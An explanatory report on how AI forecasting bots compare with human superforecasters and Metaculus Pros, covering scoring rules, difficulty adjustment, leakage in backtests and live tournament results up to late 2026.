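# The accuracy gap between AI forecasting bots and human superforecasters

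## How forecasts are scored and which humans they are compared with

AI forecasting bots are programs that use large language models to estimate the probability of future events. A bot takes a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by a certain date, searches for relevant news and submits a probability, with no human help on the question itself. Researchers compare bots' accuracy with that of the best human forecasters, and the result depends on which score they use and which humans they choose. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. In September the forecasting platform Metaculus described in *FutureEval Spring Results*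 a tournament in which nine of ten human experts had each outscored every bot. The two results are compatible because the tests used different scores and different groups of humans.

### The Brier score and the Brier Index

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, the paper that introduced the Institute's benchmark, define it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Giving 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some older work on human forecasters uses Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes and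 so comes out twice as large. A 0.20 there is a 0.10 here.)

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has a worse expected score of 0.30. Scoring by the unsquared error would reward exaggeration, because the 70% forecast would have an expected error of 0.42 and the 100% forecast 0.30.

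The same calculation shows why a Brier score means little unless you know which questions it came from. The best expected score is 0.21 on events with a true 70% chance of happening and about 0.05 on events with a 95% chance, so a mediocre forecaster given the more predictable events will look better than an excellent one given the less predictable ones.

Brier scores are also hard to read because they are squared, so ForecastBench now publishes a rescaled version called the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it as (1 − √Brier) × 100 in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Perfect forecasts score 100, forecasting 50% every time scores 50, and being completely confident in the wrong outcome every time scores 0. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70, and 0.04 becomes 80.

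An index of 70 does not mean that the forecaster got 70% of the questions right. As Kučinskas and colleagues point out, a forecaster who gives a 51% chance to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't favors the correct outcome every time but has an index of 51. Because the index uses the square root of the Brier score, the same Brier gap looks larger between strong forecasters than between weak ones. Cutting a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18 adds 2.3 index points, while cutting it from 0.10 to 0.08 adds 3.3.

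The Institute first described the index as strictly proper but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the unsquared error, which rewards exaggeration. This problem mostly disappears when the index covers many questions. In the Institute's example with ten independent questions, the best strategy is already very close to reporting the probabilities one believes, and ForecastBench scores each system on hundreds. The index also doesn't change any ranking, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before converting them.

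### Adjusting for difficulty

Raw Brier scores compare forecasters fairly when they all answer the same questions. In a benchmark that runs for years, forecasters answer different questions because new models keep arriving and old questions keep resolving. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.10 on questions where the market price, read as a probability, scored 0.12. Forecaster B scores 0.08 on other questions, where the market scored 0.06. B has the better (lower) raw score, but A beat the market by 0.02 and B lost to it by 0.02, so A has the better score after adjusting for the market's.

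ForecastBench makes this subtraction for its market questions, the half of its questions that come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. An adjusted score of zero means the forecaster was as accurate as the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions. The market's score was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173.

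To return scores to a familiar range, ForecastBench then adds the market's average error over the whole question pool and converts the sum to the Brier Index. That average changes as questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the pool had become harder, although their forecasts and adjusted score had stayed the same. Index figures from different months are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecaster.

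The other half are dataset questions, which the benchmark generates from data series, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. These have no market price to subtract. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger write in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed-effects model for these questions. The model treats each score as the sum of two numbers, one for how hard the question was and one for how inaccurate the forecaster is, and estimates all of these numbers together from the record of who answered what.

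In a hypothetical example, bot X scores 0.10 on one batch of questions and 0.16 on a second, which suggests that the second is harder by 0.06. Y answers only the first batch and scores 0.08, while Z answers only the second and scores 0.13. Subtracting 0.06 from Z's score gives 0.07, slightly better than Y's, even though Y and Z answered no questions in common. The comparison is only as reliable as the difficulty estimate from X. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, then their best-performing model, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two were compared through a chain of intermediate models.

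In the Institute's simulations, which Dominus summarises, adjusted scores produced a ranking that correlated 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. However, subtracting the reference's score assumes that a hard question raises every forecaster's error as much as it raises the reference's. Dominus found that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so the adjustment slightly favours most forecasters on hard market questions. For the superforecasters' mix of questions the effect was negligible, moving their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

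### The head-to-head score

Metaculus avoids the adjustment by comparing bots and humans on the same questions, and it uses logarithms in place of squares. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, the log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The head-to-head score is the difference between two log scores, times 100. If the event happens, that comes to:

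100 × ln(bot's probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. If the bots gave 70% and the human team 80%, and the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't happen, the score uses the probabilities they gave to that outcome, 30% and 20%, and is about +41. The bot team's average score of −1.25 in spring 2026 means that the probability it gave to the actual outcome was about 1% lower than the humans', in the geometric mean.

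The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 head-to-head points if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't. The same move worsens the Brier score by 0.018 if the event doesn't happen. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants to forecast rare, consequential events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% is important. It also limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, since a forecast of zero for an event that happened would score minus infinity.

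The two scores can produce different winners. Suppose a bot gives each of fifty unlikely events a 0.1% chance, a human gives each 5%, and one event happens. The bot has the slightly better Brier score, 0.0200 against 0.0205. But the human wins on the head-to-head score by an average of 2.9 points, because the bot gave the event that happened such a low probability.

For numeric questions, such as the price of petrol next month, forecasters submit a whole probability distribution. The score uses the height of the density curve at the true value, so a bot with half the humans' density at that point gets 100 × ln(0.5), about −69. Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every curve to prevent extreme scores. If the true value falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores the question like a yes-or-no one, using the probability the forecaster placed beyond that end of the range. ForecastBench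 has so far asked only yes-or-no questions, so its results don't measure accuracy on numeric ones.

### The human benchmarks

The general public is the lowest human benchmark. For ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues surveyed people with little or no forecasting experience and took the median answer to each question.

A platform crowd is much stronger. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, a median of all its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, and reports that this prediction has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Prediction market prices provide a comparable number. When traders pay 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, the price implies roughly a 36% chance. Both benchmarks are hard to beat, but they are also public, so a bot with internet access can copy them.

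Comparisons with large groups of users are less informative, because many users barely take part. One Metaculus bot finished 33rd in the public Spring 2026 Cup, which put it in the top 3% of 1,130 human participants, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*. But only 54 of them had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, and 33rd place in a group of 54 is below the middle.

Metaculus compares the bots in its tournaments with Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their record on the site and the clarity of their written reasoning. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* explains that Metaculus pays them so that each question gets enough human attention. In spring 2026, ten Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

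Superforecasters are a separate group, first identified during a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical questions, most with horizons of between a month and a year. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of volunteers. Each year the project designated roughly the top 2% of its forecasters as superforecasters and had them work together in teams. Selecting people this way makes sense only if accuracy persists, and it seems to. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) describe a growing body of research in which forecasters with a strong record tend to remain accurate.

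Superforecasters do not always work under the same conditions, though. ForecastBench's human scores come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It adds that the original project's randomised trials found teams more accurate than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in making this objection, but the objection is reasonable and suggests that the benchmark understates how accurate such a group can be at its best.

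### Medians, teams and individuals

Most of these benchmarks are medians of many forecasts, which alone makes them hard to beat. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, while the median forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.517 and the median forecast scores 0.49. In both cases, the median forecast scores better than the three people do on average.

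On any one question, some forecaster in a group usually beats the group's median forecast, but it is rarely the same forecaster each time. In the next example, all three events happen, and each forecaster misjudges a different one.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.24 |
| Forecaster B | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Forecaster C | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0.24 |
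| Median | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.04 |

The median beats everybody, because it discards each person's mistake. If all three had misjudged the same event, it would have kept the mistake.

A bot faces a much harder contest against the median of ten experts than against one expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared single models with the superforecaster median. A reader objected to this on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for individuals to be compared with individuals, or crowds with crowds. Metaculus has run several contests between bots and Pros. In the last quarter of 2024, its bot "team" was a single bot, which it compared with the median of ten Pros. In spring 2026, it compared ten bots with ten Pros. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, groups of two to ten bots scored around −2, and much larger groups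 did clearly worse as weaker bots were added.

A single bot's forecast can combine several forecasts or models. The bots that Metaculus runs itself generally forecast each question five times and submit a combination of the answers, and the leading system on ForecastBench in July 2026 combined several models. This gives such a bot some of the advantage of a crowd, though probably less than it would get from the same number of independent forecasts, since repeated runs of one model are likely to share many of the same mistakes.

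## Testing on past questions, and how the answers leak in

The surest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait to see what happens. That can take months or years, and by then newer models have often replaced the one being tested. Researchers therefore often run backtests, in which a bot answers questions about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. A backtest gives hundreds of scored forecasts at once, and researchers can repeat it for every new model.

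The result is meaningful only if the bot has no information from after the pretend date. The humans it is compared with made their forecasts before the outcomes were known. If later information reaches the bot, which researchers call temporal leakage, its score partly reflects that information rather than forecasting skill.

### Autocast and the first gap

Zou, Xiao and colleagues built an early backtest, Autocast, in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022). They collected 6,707 questions, about half of them resolved, from three public forecasting tournaments. They also assembled more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date. To keep later news from revealing the answers, they let the models search only articles from before each question closed or resolved. The test questions all resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022.

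On true/false questions, where guessing would get 50%, the best model was right 65.4% of the time and the human crowd 92.4%. On multiple-choice questions the gap was wider, with the model right 36.9% of the time and the crowd 81.0%. The crowd's figures come from its last forecast before each question closed, when it was most accurate, so they don't measure how well people foresee events months ahead. The gap was still real, because the models could read the news up to the same point and any leakage would have helped them.

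The models were small and already old, and stronger ones couldn't simply be tested on the same questions. *AutoCast++* (2023), a follow-up that improved the news search, left out newer language models because their training data might contain the answers. Every backtest with a fixed set of questions eventually has this problem.

### A system that approached the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a much stronger system around GPT-4. The system first writes search queries, some from the question itself and some from sub-questions. For an election, it might search for campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarizes the ones that pass. GPT-4 reads the fifteen most relevant summaries. Following its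 prompt, it restates the question, argues for both outcomes, weighs the arguments and gives a first probability. It then checks whether that number is overconfident and compares it with how often similar events have happened before (the base rate).

The researchers also fine-tuned a second version of GPT-4, training it further on examples of good forecasts. They generated 73,632 written forecasts for older questions and kept the 13,253 that beat the crowd's forecast but were within 15 percentage points of it. They set the limit because a forecast can beat the crowd by being overconfident and lucky. They then trained the model on the 6,000 most recent forecasts they had kept. The final system takes three forecasts from each version of GPT-4 and combines the six with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

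The test set had 914 yes-or-no questions from five platforms, all published after the models' stated training cutoffs. The system forecast each question at up to five simulated dates between its opening and its scheduled close. Using the scheduled close instead of the actual resolution date kept the dates from hinting at the answer, because a question such as "Will this happen by June?" resolves early only if the answer is yes.

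| Questions and dates included | Share of forecasts | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd forecast between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Same, plus an early date and at least five relevant articles | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The best single model without news scored 0.208, so the full system closed about half the gap with the crowd. Most of that improvement came from the news search and the fine-tuning, since the system scored 0.206 with neither.

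The bottom two rows are the basis for the paper's claim that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". The researchers found the favorable conditions on a separate set of questions, which was good practice, but the result is still much weaker evidence than the overall score. When a well-calibrated crowd gives probabilities between 30% and 70%, its expected Brier score is at best 0.21, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. The selection removes the questions on which the crowd knows most and leaves those on which it can do only a little better than answering 50%. The system's lead of 0.007 is a little over 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual significance threshold of about two, and the researchers warn that their standard errors are probably too small. Selecting the questions also requires the crowd's forecast. In the abstract of the later conference version, Halawi and colleagues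 changed "in some settings" to "in a certain relaxed setting".

### FiveThirtyNine

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a bot called FiveThirtyNine, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported that the bot was 87.7% accurate on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The bot was simpler than Halawi and colleagues' system and used no fine-tuning. It searched for articles, summarized the facts, weighed reasons for and against, and adjusted a tentative probability.

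Phan and colleagues called their bot "superhuman" because they reasoned that crowds of forecasters are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches a crowd is too. The bot had at best matched the crowd. Its lead of 0.7 percentage points on 177 questions is about one question, and the reported margin of error was 1.4 points. On the Brier score, the bot was slightly behind, at 0.0999 against the crowd's 0.0952. It moved ahead, to 0.0934, only after its forecasts, but not the crowd's, were adjusted with Platt scaling, a statistical correction for forecasts that are systematically too cautious or too bold.

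Danny Halawi, first author on the earlier paper, then ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot trailed the crowd by about as much as it beat someone who answers 50% every time. Halawi reported this in a social media thread rather than a paper, so the result deserves some caution. The new questions were also harder, since the crowd did worse on them too. The bot may have fallen so far behind because leakage had helped it in the original test, or because it can only keep up with the crowd on easy questions.

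There were good reasons to suspect leakage, though. Phan and colleagues had assumed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Halawi found that the model had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives. That happened late that month, and the Metaculus dataset included a question about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reported that the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November.

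The news search was another likely source of leaked answers. FiveThirtyNine relied on a search engine's date filter to hide later articles. One critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of an example in the bot's announcement, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The critic later found that the bot's code checked for tags showing when a page was last updated, but doubted that those tags were reliable.

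FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, included FiveThirtyNine in a critique of four 2024 papers that claimed roughly human-level forecasting or better. The company disclosed a conflict of interest, because much of its work would be obsolete if a simple program built around a language model could forecast better than humans. It also withdrew one criticism after a reader pointed out it had misread how Phan and colleagues calculated their scores. Most of the remaining criticisms are easy to check against the papers. FutureSearch considered Halawi and colleagues' paper the best of the four but objected to its claim that the system "nears" the crowd. The paper calls a Brier difference of 0.02 a large margin when comparing models with guessing, so trailing the crowd by 0.03 should count as large too. In another of the four papers, Hsieh and colleagues compared human forecasts from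 April 15, 2024 with AI forecasts from an unspecified later date, relying on Google's date filter to hide the news in between.

FutureSearch concluded that bots might already be more accurate than average or even experienced forecasters, but that it was very unlikely any bot was close to the crowd or to a top 2% Metaculus forecaster.

One of FiveThirtyNine's authors replied that the team had screened out leaks more rigorously than the critics assumed, and Dan Hendrycks, who leads the center, defended the word "superhuman". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the system had a filter for articles that obviously contained later information, but that such filters miss some leaks. Many of the leaks the paper describes don't involve wrongly dated articles.

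### Other ways the answers get in

Backtests use questions that have already resolved, and sometimes that is enough to reveal the answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have done in 2026. If that question appears in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by then. When a question is about whether something will happen before a distant deadline, early resolution means the answer is yes. Halawi and colleagues' dataset of questions resolved by January 2024 included one about whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2036.

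Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of the questions in PROPHET, a later benchmark, were trivial for a similar reason. A bot can exploit this only if it detects that it is in a backtest. Researchers can prevent this exploit by keeping only questions that could have resolved either way by the date of the test.

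The problem is worse when researchers use a language model to write questions from old news articles, because news mostly covers things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. To measure how much such questions give away, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on part of the dataset and tested it on later questions without giving it any news articles. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, where chance would be 25%. The model predates the events, so it must have relied on how the questions and answers were written. On yes-or-no questions, where chance would be 50%, it got only 55% right on those from Metaculus and 59% on those from the prediction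 market Manifold.

Search engines can leak answers even when every article has the right date, because their rankings reflect what later turned out to matter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, though the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 brought up the city's Institute of Virology. A bot reading such results would get a strong hint about which old stories would become important. Deleting articles that mention later events doesn't help, because the articles in these results need not mention any.

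A model's training data may also include material from after its published cutoff. AI companies publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and don't guarantee that it contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, one month later than the official date, it correctly answered November 15. They acknowledge that this could have been a lucky guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. It is safer to test models only on events from after their public release. Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't seem to work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to do this.

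Even without leaks, a backtest with hundreds of questions is less informative than it sounds, because one event can decide many of the answers. Many questions about US policy in 2025, for example, depended on who won the 2024 election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that determines whether a second, biased coin lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. Before the hidden toss, the honest forecast for each flip of the second coin is 50%, which has an expected log score of −0.69 (higher is better). A forecaster who always says two thirds has an expected score of −0.64 if the hidden toss makes heads more likely and −0.87 if it doesn't. The honest forecaster does better on average but almost never comes first, because someone who gambled on the right outcome scores higher in either case. If researchers compare many bots over the same few months, the winner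 may well have been overconfident and lucky.

Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that these faults inflated earlier results. They argue that nobody can tell, which is enough reason not to treat those results as evidence of parity.

### Cleaner backtests and their limits

Testing a model only on events from after its release leaves few questions to use. Companies now release models soon after their training data ends and replace them quickly, so there are even fewer questions, and most concern the next few weeks or months. ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but it has to wait for the outcomes before it can score the forecasts.

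Another approach is to replace the live search engine with a frozen archive, as Zou and colleagues did. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) does this with a much larger archive of about 18.8 million articles from March 2025 to May 2026. It dates each article from the publisher's data or, failing that, from when a web crawler saved the page, and it screens the questions for leaked outcomes. Its search tool uses a language model from 2025, which can't have learned which articles would become important because of events in 2026. Later edits to an article could still get through if the publisher didn't change its date.

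Researchers can also measure how often answers leak. The developers of AIA Forecaster, a bot from 2025, reported a backtest in which its Brier score was 0.108 and the superforecaster median's was 0.111. They found leaked information in 1.65% of the bot's search results. That rate is low, but a bot reads many search results for each question, and the lead was only 0.003. If a leak reduces a typical question's score from 0.111 to zero, leaks on about 3% of questions would produce the entire lead.

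None of these controls stop a bot from copying human forecasts that already existed on the pretend date. On Manifold, for example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their reasoning. Human forecasters can also look at the crowd's forecast, but they have an incentive to beat it.

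Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving bots the crowd's forecast openly and measuring how much they improve on it. Halawi and colleagues had already done something similar by averaging their system's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight. The combination scored 0.146, compared with 0.149 for the crowd alone. The system's forecasts seem to have contained a little information that the crowd's lacked, even though they were clearly worse on their own.

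## Testing bots and humans on the same live questions

In a live test, bots and humans forecast the same events before they happen. This rules out temporal leakage, and because both answer the same questions, their scores can be compared without adjusting for difficulty.

Live tests on shared questions have been small, with between 23 and about 100 questions each, because people have to write new questions and human forecasters have to research each one. Nearly all the questions concern the next few months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

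### Early live tests

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and drew 843 people. They used its 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon. For each question, GPT-4 received the background text and a prompt telling it to reason like a superforecaster, then gave one forecast and never revised it. Schoenegger and Park compared each forecast with the crowd's median at the end of the same day, so that the humans couldn't gain from later updates.

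GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07, a statistically significant gap even with only 23 questions. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of them. GPT-4 did not do significantly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, but the margin of error on its score was about 0.08, so its forecasts may still have had some value.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, then tested whether a crowd of models would do better than one. They asked twelve models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, for three forecasts on each question within 48 hours of its opening, and used the median. The human benchmark was the median forecast in a later Metaculus tournament with 925 participants. On 31 yes-or-no questions, the models scored 0.20 and the people 0.19, a difference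 that was not statistically significant.

That result is weak evidence of parity, because 31 questions are enough to detect only a large difference. The researchers also tested for equivalence, but only to within a "medium" effect, conventionally half a standard deviation. In the GPT-4 study, half a standard deviation was about 0.07. If the scores varied as much here, the test could not rule out a gap of 0.06, which was the human crowd's whole advantage over always answering 50%.

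The twelve models together also scored no better than GPT-4 alone had in the earlier tournament. The gap closed because the human score worsened from 0.07 to 0.19, presumably because the new questions were harder. The models' average forecast was significantly above 50%, although only about half of the events happened.

According to Metaculus, a separate experiment with 991 people by Schoenegger and other researchers found that an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasters 24% to 28% more accurate. Metaculus's Pros also use language models, so the human benchmark may rise as the models improve.

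### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus has compared bots with its Pro Forecasters since the third quarter of 2024. Ben Wilson, the Metaculus engineer who runs the comparisons, describes the procedure in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the full report on the spring 2026 tournament.

That spring, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus released a question to them every two hours and closed it 90 minutes later. It also gave a random sample of 100 questions to ten Pros, who had three days for each. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of those three days, so they may sometimes have had fresher news than a Pro who answered early and didn't return to the question. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, which kept the bots from copying the Pros. One of the 100 questions had an ambiguous outcome, which left 99.

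To choose the bots that would face the Pros, Metaculus ranked them on the questions that the Pros hadn't received and took the top ten. Choosing them by their scores on the 99 questions used for the comparison would have favored the bots, because the highest scores on any set of questions are partly due to luck. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

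The table gives the bot team's head-to-head scores, which are negative when the bots did worse than the Pros. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots gave to what happened, relative to the Pros' probability. The summer 2026 score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
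|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0, calculated from the p-value of 0.935 | 0.3% lower |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four tournaments. The bots seemed to fall further behind between 2024 and mid-2025, even though the models were improving. This may be mostly noise, as Wilson points out that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all four quarters. The bot teams also changed. An earlier selection method produced a team of nine bots in Q3 2024 and, as *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* reports, a single bot in Q4.

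In early 2025 Metaculus also added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which the bots handled badly. In Q2 2025 they scored −23.2 on numeric questions and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. They scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, not far from their 2024 scores.

The improvement of nearly 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. It is hard to tell whether the improvement was gradual, because the series has no score for fall 2025. Metaculus ran a bot tournament that season, and *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covers its entrants, but the later reports list no comparison between those bots and Pros.

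### How much a near tie shows

The spring interval runs from the Pros being almost five points ahead to the bots being more than two points ahead, which rules out bot deficits close to those of 2025. This is good evidence that the gap has shrunk a great deal, but it doesn't show that the gap has closed.

Settling the matter would take many more questions. The spring margin of error was 3.62 points, and such margins shrink with the square root of the number of questions. If the true gap is 1.25 points, the margin has to fall to 1.25 before the interval can be expected to exclude zero:

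99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions

Even with 830 shared questions, there would be only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because the measured gap comes out smaller than the true one half the time. An 80% chance would require about 1,700 questions. At roughly 100 shared questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, Metaculus would need almost three years to collect 830, and the bots would have changed by then.

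The summer score is closer to zero but less precise. Wilson reports that the change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784). Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of about −1.0 and an interval of about −4.1 to 2.1, which is only slightly narrower than the interval from spring alone.

One surprising outcome can also move a season's average by more than the gap between bots and Pros. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The Pros said 78%, partly because Musk had attended the previous two, and the bots said 20%. The question resolved no, which gives the bots a 129-point advantage on that question. Spread over 99 questions, that is 1.3 points, slightly more than the Pros' lead in spring 2026.

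In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice ones and +3.47 on numeric ones. These samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numeric ones.

Numeric questions complicate the comparison further because bots submit their probability curves through software, while humans draw theirs on a screen. On questions such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, some bot makers put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving their forecasts. Metaculus converted the affected questions to a format that removes this advantage.

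### Individual Pros and the Metaculus Cup

The individual results favored the humans more clearly, at least in spring. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth Pro. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

The teams can nearly tie despite these rankings partly because the Pros discuss the questions, while the bots forecast separately. Each Pro's own forecast therefore already has some of the benefit of a group, but the bots gain from one another only when Metaculus combines their answers.

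The ranking also adds up points across questions, which penalizes bots that miss some. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had a better average in spring than six of the ten Pros but answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average was very uncertain, and the Pros' averages had margins of error of six to eight points, so the drop in the number of Pros ahead of every bot, from nine to four, is probably due partly to progress and partly to luck.

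Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a public competition with about 50 or 60 questions a season. According to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), the top bot came 25th in the Cup that ended in June 2025. In the next Cup, that summer, a bot from the startup Mantic ranked eighth of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten. Wilson cautioned in the same report that the Cup had few questions and that most entrants were amateurs.

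In the spring 2026 Cup, two humans finished first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. The blogger Scott Alexander reported the result in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) and concluded that humans and AIs were in "a statistical dead heat." *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the summer Cup's interim standings on August 20, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. Metaculus lists the fall Cup as running until January 1, 2027.

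De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has some reason to favor the bots, but he likens these finishes to exhibition results and doesn't think they establish equality. That seems right, because with many bots in the field, one or two can finish near the top by luck, and nobody selects the best bots beforehand on a separate set of questions. In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" and citing the Cup and ForecastBench. The Pro tournament results are compatible with bots equaling top humans but provide no evidence yet that bots beat them.

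### What made the bots better

Better models explain much of the improvement. Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots, each with a different model but the same short prompt, which has changed little since 2024. The prompt contains a summary of the news and instructions to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about.

For a while, these simple bots were among the best. One using OpenAI's o1 model won the bot tournament in Q1 2025, and one using its successor, o3, came second of 96 in the next quarter. A third, which kept the older GPT-4o, fell from 4th to 17th to 44th over three quarters as its rivals improved. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* concluded that accuracy depended more on the model than on the scaffold, the program around the model that searches for news and combines answers.

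More time to reason seems to help too. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting did better all eight times. For GPT-5.1 it raised the average peer score from 4.6 to 11.3. (A peer score compares a forecaster with the other entrants on the same questions, and zero is average.)

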